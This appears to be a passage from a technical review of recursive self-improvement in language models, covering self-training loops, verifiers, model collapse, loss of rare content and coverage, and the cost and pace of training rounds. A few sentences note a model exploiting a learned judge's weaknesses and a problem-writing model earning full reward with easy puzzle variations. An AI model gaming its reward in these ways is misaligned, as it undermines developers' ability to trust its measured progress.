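| Method, Qwen-2.5-7B | Average pass@1 after ten campaigns | Runs |
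|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE, stopping early and keeping the best version | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO, stopping early and keeping the best version | 17.0% | 3 |

Changing the training method to GRPO helped the model carry progress from one campaign to the next, but scores still fell by about 17 points between the peak and the end of each campaign. Penalties for moving too far from an earlier version of the model didn't prevent the collapse either. Even the best method ended below 25%, the score at which the long run began, although the two settings may not be directly comparable.

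Other results in the same paper suggest that the measurements are noisy and the collapse is less complete than the main curve implies. Lin restarted training from the version at the peak and from one that had collapsed. After 20 more steps, the first scored 81% and the second scored zero, but their averages over those 20 steps were 27% and 24%, and a version from between the two averaged 31%. In another set of five runs, with three campaigns of 50 steps, basic REINFORCE ended at 22.5% on average, and Lin counted none of the runs as a collapse. There is good evidence that scores can fall under a correct reward, but how far they usually fall is much less certain.

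Separate rounds of finetuning can also end in decline. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports on four families of coding models that trained on their own programs for five rounds. Either an external review or the model itself filtered the programs. The choice of filter affected how far each model's scores fell, but every model finished below its starting score on both tests.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss some of the damage from repeated self-training. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), models went through six rounds of self-training and answered the same 600 multiple-choice questions after each. Their accuracy stayed close to where it began, but they became steadily more confident, including in their wrong answers. This might harm the next round of training if the model's confidence were used to choose the data.

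### A direct test for compounding

The pass@k comparison shows whether a model has gone beyond its starting point, but not whether it has become better at producing improvements. A model could pass this test even as its gains shrink from round to round. The gains might also shrink only because the easy problems have run out, even though the model is getting better at writing training data.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng explain why the history of a single run can't show whether later versions of the model are better improvers. Each version works only from the state the run has reached, so the history mixes the effect of a better improver with that of a different starting point. In their example, any improver adds 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. A run that visits A first and B later will seem to have found a much better improver, even though all the improvers are equally good.

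Their solution is a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget. In the reflective loop, the improver is the model that writes and selects the training data. Developers could have the models from rounds 1 and 4 each prepare a training set of the same size at the same cost, then train identical copies of the original model on the two sets. If the copy trained on round 4's data did better, the loop would have improved its own ability to improve. The gains would compound only if this advantage kept growing in later rounds. Costello and colleagues came close to such a test when they compared two models as authors of training data, but those models differed in size and were not two stages of one loop.

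Very few studies have directly compared earlier and later improvement procedures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed to have a better improvement procedure, four compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets. Only 22% of the 90 had repeated the whole loop and independently tested at least two of the repeats. A language model did much of the initial coding of the studies and made many mistakes, but a person independently checked the comparisons behind the figure of four.

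A self-improvement loop can appear to make progress even when none of its changes help. Suppose a system tries 99 changes that have no effect, scores each on a noisy test and keeps any that beats the best score so far. On average, it will accept about four of them, and its score will appear to rise by 2.5 times the typical error in a score. If that error is 2 points, the apparent improvement is 5 points. Developers can avoid this by testing the final model on problems that weren't used to choose it.

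### The shapes of the gain curves

| Experiment | Verifier | Rounds | Gain in each round | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Known answers | Until gains stopped | Rose, then levelled off | Shrinking |
| ReST-EM, programming | Program tests | A few | Mostly in the first | Shrinking |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model's own grades | 3 | Better in every round | Constant, over a short run |
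| Costello and colleagues, Gemma2-2B | Known answers | 4 | 10.6, 3.5, 0.9 and 0.7 points | Shrinking |
| Costello and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | Known answers | 3 | 14.7, 1.2 and 0.1 points | Shrinking |
| rStar-Math | Known answers and running code | 4 | Still improving in the last | Constant or slowly shrinking |
| Longer addition | Agreement and other filters | Many | Longer sums each time, sometimes by growing steps | Constant or growing |
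| R-Zero | Majority vote | Several | Smaller later on, as labels got worse | Shrinking |
| Yue and colleagues, new problems | Known answers | 450 steps, in three equal parts | 14.9, 2.0 and 1.2 points | Shrinking |
| Strozzi, easy tasks | Exact checker | 2 | 7.2 and 1.9 points | Shrinking |
| Strozzi, hard tasks | Exact checker | 2 | 5.1 and 2.8 points | Shrinking |
| Lin, long run | Program tests | 200 steps | Up 56 points, then down almost to zero | None: the gain turns negative |
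| *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* | External or self-review | 5 | Below the start by the end | None: the total gain is negative |

Better verifiers don't by themselves stop the gains from shrinking as the loop is repeated. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where the verifier is most reliable, but Strozzi's gains shrank even with a checker that never made a mistake. A reliable verifier makes each round's data correct but doesn't make it more useful than the previous round's.

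The supply of problems seems to matter more. Costello and colleagues and Yue and colleagues kept training on the same problems, and their models soon had little left to learn from them. Gains lasted longer in the addition experiments, which raised the difficulty in every round, and in rStar-Math, which kept adding problems that its search had just become able to solve. AlphaGo Zero had the same advantage, because its opponent improved whenever it did. These projects differ in too many other ways to prove the point, and R-Zero shows that harder problems create a new difficulty when the labels come from a vote.

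If the gains shrink in a regular way, a few rounds may be enough to estimate the model's limit. Sun et al. (2026), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, fit a curve to training progress and use it to calculate that limit. We can make a rough estimate for Gemma2-2B by assuming that each gain after the fourth round is half the one before. All further rounds together would add another 0.7 points, and the model would level off at about 58%, only slightly above where Costello and colleagues stopped.

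## Why a loop stalls or degrades

Most experiments that repeated the loop saw smaller gains within a few rounds, and a few left the model worse than when it started. One cause is that a model training on its own outputs may have nothing new to learn from them. In the 2022 post *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony discussed whether a model could become a great writer by training on its own short stories. In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern suggested asking of any such method, "where is new information coming from?"

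### Where new information comes from

The rules of Go determine everything about the game, so a program that has them can keep learning by playing. French can't be worked out from a set of rules in this way. Gwern describes how OpenAI finetuned a small version of GPT-3 on translations written by a large one. The small model became much better at translating into French, although the training set of simple sentences contained very little information about the language. Gwern's explanation is that the small model already knew French but was unsure what kind of text to produce, and finetuning removed that uncertainty. Retraining on majority answers similarly brings out the best ability the model already has, and further training then adds little.

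Reflection can't reliably supply facts that were missing from a model's training. For example, most French nouns ending in *-age*, such as *voyage* and *fromage*, are masculine, but *plage* (beach) is feminine. If a model had never seen the gender of *plage*, reasoning about its ending would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

Most subjects lie somewhere between Go and French nouns.

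| Subject | What more thinking can reveal | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Good moves | Nothing beyond the rules |
| Mathematics | Proofs and counterexamples | Which questions people care about |
| Programming | What a program does, if the model can run it | What users want it to do |
| Experimental science | Predictions, links between published results, better experiments | Measurements |
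| Strategy | What follows from assumptions about rivals | How the rivals actually behave |
| French noun genders | Patterns in word endings | The exceptions |

A little outside information can help a model a lot if the model has prepared for it. Gwern imagines a Go program that hasn't been given the komi, the points awarded to the player who moves second. The program could master the game for every plausible komi, and then a person would only have to tell it the actual value for it to play at full strength. A model could likewise prepare for an experiment by working out what each possible result would imply.

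### Making implied knowledge usable

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems at first to rule out self-improvement. If a new model learns about the world only through an old model's outputs, then

I(world; new model) ≤ I(world; old model)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Training on its own outputs can't tell the model anything about the world that the old model didn't contain.

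The inequality doesn't measure how hard that information is to use. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 adds no information in this sense, because the number already determines them, but it still helps someone who needs the factors. Zenil points out in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026) that the same inequality applies to a theorem prover and a simple curve-fitting program when they work from the same evidence, so it can't show which will discover more.

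Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, turned this idea into a theory of sharpening, which starts from the fact that a model can easily calculate the probability of a complete answer but may have difficulty finding its most probable one. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time. After "The" it chooses evenly among three endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After "A" it always gives the same ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. If the model picks the most probable word at each step, it starts with "The" and doesn't produce its most probable answer, which starts with "A".

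In the simplest version of the theory, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the starting model. Reinforcement learning then has this target:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

β controls how strongly training holds the model near its previous behaviour. With β at 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to total 100%. If developers repeat this, using each new model to supply the next reward, the share of the most likely answer rises from 40% to 57%, then 84%, then 99%. After three rounds, more training can add almost nothing. As with majority voting, the training helps only if the most likely answer is right.

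Huang, Block and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and scores them needs a number of samples at least proportional to a "coverage coefficient". This is the average of 1/p over all questions, where p is the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. If p is 20% on half the questions and 1% on the rest, the coefficient is (5 + 100)/2 = 52.5. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes succeed with fewer samples.

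The theory covers the gains from making many attempts in parallel. Huang, Block and colleagues cite other work showing that training can't, in general, compress long step-by-step reasoning into immediate answers. The example of long division is consistent with this.

### Why unfiltered samples teach nothing

Suppose developers skip the verifier and train a model on everything it writes. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes output y. Training on y changes the weights in the direction that raises log p(y) fastest, which mathematicians write as the gradient ∇ log p(y). The model writes y with probability p(y), so the average change points in the direction

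Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y). The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

For example, suppose a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and a single adjustable number sets the balance between them. Each A in the training data pushes that number up by 0.2 units, and each B pushes it down by 0.8. A appears four times as often as B, so the pushes cancel.

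Adding a verifier breaks the balance. If a(y) is the chance that the verifier accepts y, the average push becomes

Σ p(y) a(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) a(y) = ∇A

where A is now the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts. Training therefore moves the model towards outputs that the verifier accepts more often, and the verifier supplies the whole direction of the change. If it accepts every output at the same rate, the average push is zero again.

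Sampling temperature can also upset the balance. At a temperature of 1, the model's samples follow its own probabilities. At 0.5, sampling squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the 80/20 model writes A 94% of the time. If a new model learns to match those samples and developers also sample from it at 0.5, A's share rises to 99.6%. The model becomes more certain even though nothing has checked whether A is right.

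### Drift and the loss of rare items

The zero holds only on average, and a real training set contains a finite number of samples. If the 80/20 model writes ten answers, nine of them may happen to be A. A new model that matches this set will answer A 90% of the time, and the next set will start from there, with nothing to pull the model back to 80%.

These random changes reduce variety over time. One way to measure variety is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, which is 32% for the 80/20 model. Zenil calculates that each round of training on N samples removes an average of 1/N of the remaining variety. With ten samples per round, variety falls from 32% to about 11% after ten rounds, while with 10,000 samples per round it barely changes.

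A large training set usually keeps common content but can lose rare content. Suppose a model writes 1,000 descriptions of musical instruments and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the hurdy-gurdy each time. The chance that the set omits the hurdy-gurdy is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each new model matches its training set exactly and writes another 1,000 descriptions, the chance that the hurdy-gurdy has disappeared grows quickly with each generation.

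| Rounds completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hurdy-gurdy is gone | 37% | 53% | 63% | 73% | 84% |

Once the instrument is gone, this process can't bring it back. Its average frequency over many runs stays at one in a thousand because it becomes more common in the few runs where it survives. A developer who runs the loop only once will probably lose it.

The reflective loop is especially vulnerable to this because the outputs it most needs are rare. A proof method that a model tries once in a thousand attempts can disappear just as the hurdy-gurdy does.

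### The model collapse experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its outputs have little variety and hardly resemble the original data. They identify two causes besides sampling error: the network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may fail to find the best weights.

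The researchers first finetuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). The model then generated a replacement for the whole training set by continuing each stretch of 64 tokens. The next model trained on that replacement and generated its own, and so on. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models. By the fifth generation, a model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

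The experiment shows what happens when models train on one another's text with no attempt to reject bad text or improve it. It is therefore a poor guide to a loop that selects its data. The models also generated text by beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so their text was probably less varied than ordinary samples would have been.

### Accumulating and filtering data

Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with keeping it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories, and they trained a fresh model either on that set alone or on that set plus all the earlier ones. Test error rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones,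 but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

They also derived how the extra error grows in linear regression, a much simpler model. If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulates, round i adds at most about 1/i² as much error as the first round. If the data is entirely model-written but the set grows each round, round i adds about 1/i as much as the first.

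| Rounds | Replace | Model-written only, growing set | Accumulate (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

The comparison suggests that more data helps, but that keeping the original data is what stops the error from growing without limit. The protection was weaker for models that generate images of faces. Their error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the images lost details such as glasses. A loop whose error stays level avoids collapse but does not improve the model.

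Filtering can do more, because it steers training toward better outputs. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting good synthetic data can prevent collapse and let models benefit from more of it. But a filter can only choose among outputs the model has produced, so it can't restore something the model no longer produces, such as the hurdy-gurdy. Strozzi's models lost some of their range even with an exact checker.

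Repeated copying can make data more orderly. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simplified setting in which successive learners settle on well-structured data. But more orderly data isn't necessarily more accurate. A series of models might come to treat every French noun ending in *-age* as masculine, which would be simpler than real French but wrong for *plage*, which is feminine.

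### How much outside data is enough

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop that resembles training on the web. Each round adds new real data and new model-written data, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. The real share of each new batch is α. They assume that a model trained only on n real examples would have an error that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−p), where a larger p means faster learning. They prove that after t rounds of the mixed loop, the error is at most roughly proportional to

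t^(−min(p, α))

The model therefore approaches the true distribution with any fixed, nonzero share of real data. If α is larger than p, the model-written text doesn't slow this rate. If α is smaller, progress can be very slow. For example, when p is 0.5, halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds if half of each batch is real, 16 times as many if a quarter is real, and 1,024 times as many if a tenth is real.

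The result is reassuring for training on web data, since people will keep writing, but less encouraging for recursive self-improvement. The theorem guarantees that the model will get closer to the distribution of the real data. If that data is human writing, the model will get closer to human writing, which recursive self-improvement is supposed to surpass. Wang and colleagues also show that if the real data has a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. A verifier that consistently misses the same kind of error would probably have a similar effect.

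### Zenil's argument

In the first version of his paper, Zenil claims that a loop must degenerate if the outside share of its data falls towards zero. Sampling gradually removes variety, and random errors accumulate because nothing corrects them. Suppose each round shifts some average property of the model's outputs by about 1 unit in a random direction. After 100 rounds, the property would typically be about 10 units from where it started. If a tenth of each round's data came from outside, the typical distance would never exceed about 2.3 units.

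A later version says this claim was too strong, because the total amount of outside information matters more than whether its share eventually vanishes. Suppose outside data makes up 1/2 of the first round, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on. The share falls towards zero, but with unlimited samples the model's error also falls towards zero, reaching 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of its original size after those three rounds. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the original error remains after any number of rounds. Random sampling errors are a separate problem, and later rounds may need more samples to control them.

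The calculation counts outside text, but a model can also get information from verdicts, such as the result of each game AlphaGo Zero played. The first version of Zenil's paper allows for such cases but argues that reliable verifiers exist only in formal settings and that a learned judge will degrade along with the model. The later version has a better test, which is whether something other than the model's current beliefs decides the result.

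| Source of the verdict | Is it independent of the model's beliefs? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or confidence | No | The model reinforces its own mistakes |
| Fixed learned judge | Partly, since it contains what people taught it | The judge learns nothing new, and the model finds its weaknesses |
| Proof checker | Yes | It covers only formal statements |
| Program tests | Yes, unless the model also guesses the expected results | The tests may miss errors |
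| Experiments | Yes | They are slow and noisy |
| Users | Yes | They may prefer pleasing answers to correct ones |

Zenil's argument therefore applies well to loops that rely on votes, confidence or a judge trained on the model's own outputs. It doesn't apply to loops with proof checkers, tests or experiments, although those loops can fail in other ways. A model that reflects on history or strategy and trains on its conclusions is much closer to the case he describes.

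Such a loop could also make the model's reflection less reliable. Once the model has learned a false claim, it may use it as a premise in later reasoning. If an argument depends on 20 separate facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, all 20 will be right in about 82% of arguments. If accuracy on each fact slips to 97%, that falls to about 54%. A small loss of knowledge that hardly affects quick answers could therefore make reflective ones much less reliable.

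### How correct rewards reduce variety

Models can lose variety even when a verifier makes no mistakes. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains this with a model that has a fixed set of strategies and uses them across many problems. Training favours the strategies that succeed most often, and the model gets worse at problems that need another strategy.

Suppose one strategy solves 70 problems out of 100 and a second solves the other 30. Before training, the model uses the first strategy on 70% of its attempts, whatever the problem, and training raises this to 95%.

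| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 58.0% | 68.0% |
| Pass@16 | 99.9% | 86.8% |

The model became much worse at 30 problems even though every reward was correct. It would have kept both strengths if it had learned which strategy suits which problem.

Rare successes can also disappear when a model makes too few attempts at each problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites work that traces lost coverage to hard problems whose rare successes are often missing from small groups of attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, it will fail all of them 85% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that problem, while successes on easier ones keep changing its weights.

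The evidence for this loss varies in quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls the result decisive. Those scores would match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop could be a single problem.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a crossover. The trained model must be significantly ahead at some small number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger number, on the same problems. A tight token limit can also create or hide a crossover, because starting models often write longer answers and so have more of them cut off.

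Loss of coverage isn't inevitable, either. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that learned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, it outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts tested. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. So a title claiming that every pass@1 gain lowers pass@k overstates what happens in real training, at least within the numbers of attempts that researchers can feasibly run.

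### Self-made problems that become too similar

A model that invents its own problems can avoid running out of them, but it may invent too few kinds. harsimony gives an example from Go, where a player learns little from predictable results, such as always losing to a superhuman opponent or soon winning every game against one who moves at random.

A yes-or-no verdict carries an average of one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.29 bits when it succeeds 5% of the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. This explains why R-Zero rewards its challenger for questions that divide the solver's answers. More detailed feedback can still help when the verdict is predictable. For example, Gwern argued that a superhuman opponent's moves would give the losing player about 80 examples of good play per game.

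A reward for medium difficulty does not depend on a problem's subject, however. Suppose a model solves string-reversal puzzles half the time. It can earn the full reward by writing variations on them, even if it never writes another geometry problem. The variations may get harder as the model improves, so its progress will look healthy. And if the model trains on the problems it writes, rare kinds of problem can disappear because they happen not to be sampled, just as rare facts do.

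A verifier can check whether a solution is correct but not whether the problem was worth solving. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate difficulty that better verification doesn't solve. Developers can require a mix of subjects, remove near-duplicates or have the model base its problems on varied human documents. These measures help because they add variety that doesn't depend on the model's habits.

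### Early signs and remedies

Each failure usually shows in some measurement before the average score falls.

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening runs out | Pass@1 approaches the majority-vote score | Harder problems or new outside information |
| Rare content disappears | Prediction gets worse on rare human text while the average holds steady | Keep the old data and add rare human text |
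| Errors build up | The model becomes more confident in answers that an outside check rejects | Independent checks, and retraining from an earlier model |
| Coverage shrinks | Pass@k falls at large k while pass@1 rises | More attempts on hard problems, and rewards for varied solutions |
| Self-made problems become too similar | Scores improve on the model's own problems but not on outside ones | A required mix of subjects, and problems based on human documents |
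| Old skills fade | Scores fall in subjects that the loop doesn't train | Mix in earlier training data |
| The model copies | Long passages match its training text | Remove the copies before training |

Copying is easy to overlook because copied text is usually fluent and accurate. A corpus full of it contains less new material than its size suggests. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which Llama 3 70B copied significantly more than Llama 3 8B, so the problem may get worse as models grow.

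Some remedies work against the immediate goal of training. To protect coverage, training can reward a group of attempts if at least one succeeds, instead of rewarding each attempt separately. This encourages the model to try different methods, but some will fail, so pass@1 may rise more slowly. Keeping a large share of human text in the training data prevents drift but also pulls the model back towards ordinary human writing.

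Developers also need to keep the models and data from earlier rounds. If a model has stopped producing a useful method, more rounds of training on its own outputs probably won't bring the method back, but an earlier version may still supply examples of it.

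## What a round costs and how fast rounds could follow

Money and time would limit even a loop that avoided these failures. In his 2023 essay, Cotton-Barratt guessed that each upgrade of a pretraining corpus would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. He also guessed that an upgrade might bring as much progress as people make in years or decades, though he warned that this guess could be far off.

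### Cotton-Barratt's estimate

He started from a corpus of one petabyte (a million gigabytes), which he assumed was the size of GPT-4's. Having GPT-4 write that much text would have cost around $10 billion at OpenAI's customer prices. He then adjusted this figure for four factors, marking the size of each adjustment as uncertain.

| Consideration | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|
| Developers may need to upgrade only part of the corpus | Lower, perhaps by several powers of ten |
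| Generating text may cost a developer much less than customers pay | Lower, perhaps by a factor of ten |
| Growing demand for computation may raise its price | Higher, perhaps by a factor of ten |
| Each kept sentence needs a lot of reflection behind it | Higher, perhaps by a few powers of ten |

The two adjustments to the price cancel out, so the total cost depends on how much of the corpus developers upgrade and how much reflection the new text needs. If they upgraded 0.01% of the corpus and reflection multiplied the cost by 100, the upgrade would cost $100 million. Upgrading 1% with a factor of 1,000 would cost $100 billion.

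The petabyte figure is probably much too large. English text takes about four bytes per token, so a petabyte would hold around 250 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's corpus, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the model trained on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats. Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3 a year later. These corpora would fill 5% or 6% of a petabyte. If nothing else changed, the correction would lower Cotton-Barratt's range to between roughly $5 million and $5 billion.

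His guess about the benefit is much harder to check, because no experiment has measured a round's gain in years of human progress. He thought that once the process worked well, it might produce centuries of progress in how to think within a year. That would follow if each round took two weeks and produced ten years of progress. If each round took six months and produced two years of progress, the loop would produce four years of progress per year.

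### The same sum at lower prices

The cost of generating a corpus is

kept tokens × thinking tokens per kept token ÷ share accepted × price per token

Suppose developers want a trillion kept tokens, half as many as in Nemotron-CC. Suppose also that the model writes 20 tokens of thinking for each token of finished text, and that the verifier accepts a quarter of the results. The model then has to generate 80 trillion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, which we assume is the price of a cheap model, this costs $80 million. At $20 per million, for a much stronger model, it costs $1.6 billion. Cotton-Barratt's essay put GPT-4's price in mid-2023 at about $100 per million, so the same job would have cost $8 billion then.

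The amount of thinking and the acceptance rate matter as much as the price:

| Thinking tokens per kept token | Share accepted | Tokens generated | Cost at $1 per million | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 80 trillion | $80 million | $1.6 billion |
| 20 | 1% | 2,000 trillion | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| 1,000 | 25% | 4,000 trillion | $4 billion | $80 billion |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 trillion | $100 billion | $2 trillion |

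The finished text would add another 5% to the first two rows and almost nothing to the others. A developer with its own processors would pay less than these prices, but it couldn't use those processors to serve customers or run experiments at the same time.

Text at the limit of what models can do would cost far more. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest solution to one of Epoch AI's open Erdős problems cost $47. If a written-up proof takes 5,000 tokens, a trillion-token corpus would hold 200 million proofs and cost $9.4 billion at that price. Including failed attempts, Epoch AI spent about $44,000 for each problem solved, which would raise the cost of the corpus to nearly $9 trillion. Nobody has 200 million worthwhile open problems to solve, either. A developer might be able to afford a large corpus of somewhat improved text that includes a small amount of superhuman work.

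Finetuning needs much less. Suppose developers want a million traces of 6,100 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical examples. They now keep the model's thinking, so before any traces are rejected, the model generates about one token for each token kept. If the verifier accepts a quarter of the traces, the model must generate 24.4 billion tokens, which cost about $24,000 at $1 per million or $490,000 at $20. For harder problems, with only one trace in a hundred accepted, the cost rises to $610,000 or $12.2 million. Many companies could afford even that, so the cost of generating traces is unlikely to stop a finetuning loop.

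### Which step sets the pace

As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to generate a token and about six to train on one, because training also computes how to adjust the weights. In the example with 80 trillion generated tokens and one trillion kept, generation takes about 27 times as much arithmetic as training on the kept tokens. If the new model also trains on 14 trillion tokens of human text, generation still takes almost twice as much arithmetic as training.

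We can roughly estimate the time involved by assuming a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and processors that can each do 10^15 operations per second. We also assume that training achieves 40% of that speed and generation 10%, since processors generally do less useful arithmetic when generating one token at a time.

| Step | Corpus round, 100,000 processors | Finetuning round, 1,000 processors |
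|---|---|---|
| Generating the data | 19 days | 14 hours |
| Training | 2.6 days | 2.5 hours |

The corpus column assumes 15 trillion training tokens in total. A larger model would take proportionally longer at both steps, and more processors would shorten both, up to a point.

Adding processors stops shortening a round sooner for reflective outputs than for ordinary text. A developer can generate a million answers in parallel, but the steps of a long argument have to be generated in order, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI allowed Astra up to 72 hours of working time per problem. If a round needs outputs of that kind, it will take at least as long as the longest of them, however many processors the developer buys.

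Evaluation takes longer as the gains get smaller. If two models score around 70%, a test needs about 1,000 questions to distinguish a four-point difference from chance, and about 17,000 for a one-point difference. Developers also have to write harder tests as models improve. The title of a METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, describes the same difficulty in measuring how much public models could help with AI research.

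The slowest step depends on the subject. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the outputs, a finetuning round could take a few days, probably spent mostly on generating the hardest traces. A corpus round would take weeks, or months with a very large model. In subjects where people or experiments have to check the outputs, as in drug trials, the checking could take longer than everything else combined, and a faster model wouldn't shorten it.

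According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of Anthropic's unreleased models completed training in 2026, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. That is one every month or two. These count as three rounds of the loop only if each model trained on the previous one's outputs, and nothing Anthropic has published shows whether that happened. If the training runs overlapped, the first model's outputs might have come too late for the second and been usable only in the third.

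### What has to hold for rounds to speed up

A better model can speed up research, but the next improvement may be harder to find. Suppose each time a model's ability doubles, research becomes *s* times as fast, and the next doubling takes *d* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before it.

| s | d | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
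| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 … |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … |
| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 16, 21, 28 … |

In the top row, the times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 48 months. In reality, something such as processors or electricity would run out first. In the bottom row, AI makes research 50% faster with every doubling, and progress still slows down. So faster research alone doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

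Economists have begun to study this question for AI research as a whole. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR about a paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could sustain itself. For the reflective loop, *s* is narrower: how much more useful training data the new model can produce in a given time. When Costello and colleagues had a much stronger model write a small model's training data, the data was hardly better than the small model's own, so *s* was close to 1 in that experiment. On problems that only the stronger model can solve, *s* might be much higher.

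Any step that doesn't get faster also limits how much faster a whole round can get. If AI speeds up four-fifths of the work in a round by ten times and leaves the rest unchanged, the round takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that four-fifths took no time at all, the round would be only five times as fast.

Money also limits how quickly rounds can follow one another. If a developer's budget grows tenfold every year and each round costs three times as much as the last, the developer can afford only about two rounds a year in the long run (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1). Rounds can keep speeding up only if the budget grows ever faster or the cost of each round rises less steeply.

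### The case for acceleration

Revenue growth is one reason to think budgets can keep up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of revenue increased. More revenue pays for more computation, which helps produce better models that bring in more revenue. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it makes up most of the total.

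AI is also doing more of the work. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for research, of which coding is only a part. He found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about quality is a strong one, since models can easily write code that is longer than necessary.

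This kind of help doesn't depend on the reflective loop, but it could speed up the loop indirectly by making generation more efficient or improving the verifiers.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, accepts that models are becoming central to their own development. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that runaway progress also requires models to keep producing better models, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to continue without losing efficiency to friction. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

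His main example is that agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but building a good model requires improving many things at once. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in late training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. A model that gets better at some tasks doesn't necessarily get better at designing experiments or building its successor. He also expects more repetition and waste as developers add agents and computation.

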